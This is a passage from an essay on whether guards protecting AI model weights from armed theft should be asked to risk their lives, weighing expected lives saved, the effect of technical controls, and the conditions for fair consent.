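Some people would say an employer shouldn't always put its guards' safety first. We ask soldiers, police officers and firefighters to risk their lives for strangers, and guards at nuclear plants accept a similar duty. If stolen weights could help someone kill many people, it seems reasonable to look for volunteers who would resist.

The numbers can make this argument look strong. Suppose that resisting adds 9 percentage points to a guard's risk of death and has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the theft. If a theft had a probability *p* of leading to a million deaths, resistance would save more lives than it cost, on average, when

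0.3 × *p* × 1,000,000 > 0.09,

which means that *p* only has to be above about one in 3.3 million. But this assumes that nothing else would stop the thieves. If output caps and encryption would defeat 99 per cent of them anyway, *p* would have to be 100 times higher, or about one in 33,000. Better technical controls therefore weaken the case for asking anyone to die.

The risk of agreeing to resist an armed raid looks small when a guard takes the job. If the chance of a raid is one in 1,000 a year, agreeing to resist adds a risk of death of 9 in 100,000 a year, while American roofers face a risk of more than 50 in 100,000. Once a raid has begun, the added risk is 9 in 100, and a guard who sincerely volunteered to resist might understandably surrender.

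For their consent to be fair, guards would need to know what the model could do and how likely they were to face an attack, which a secretive developer may not want to tell them. They would also need good equipment, training, and guaranteed support for their families if they died. If anyone is to have this role, government officers are a better choice than private guards, who would be taking the risk partly to protect a company's profits. Like soldiers, officers would serve under a government that voters can remove.

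Schelling observed that sending a small force of troops who can't escape makes a commitment to fight more convincing. An employer could copy this by locking its guards in with the attackers, but few people would find that acceptable, even if the guards volunteered.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A guard can agree to face gunfire to protect the weights, but an engineer whose child has been kidnapped can't consent on the child's behalf.
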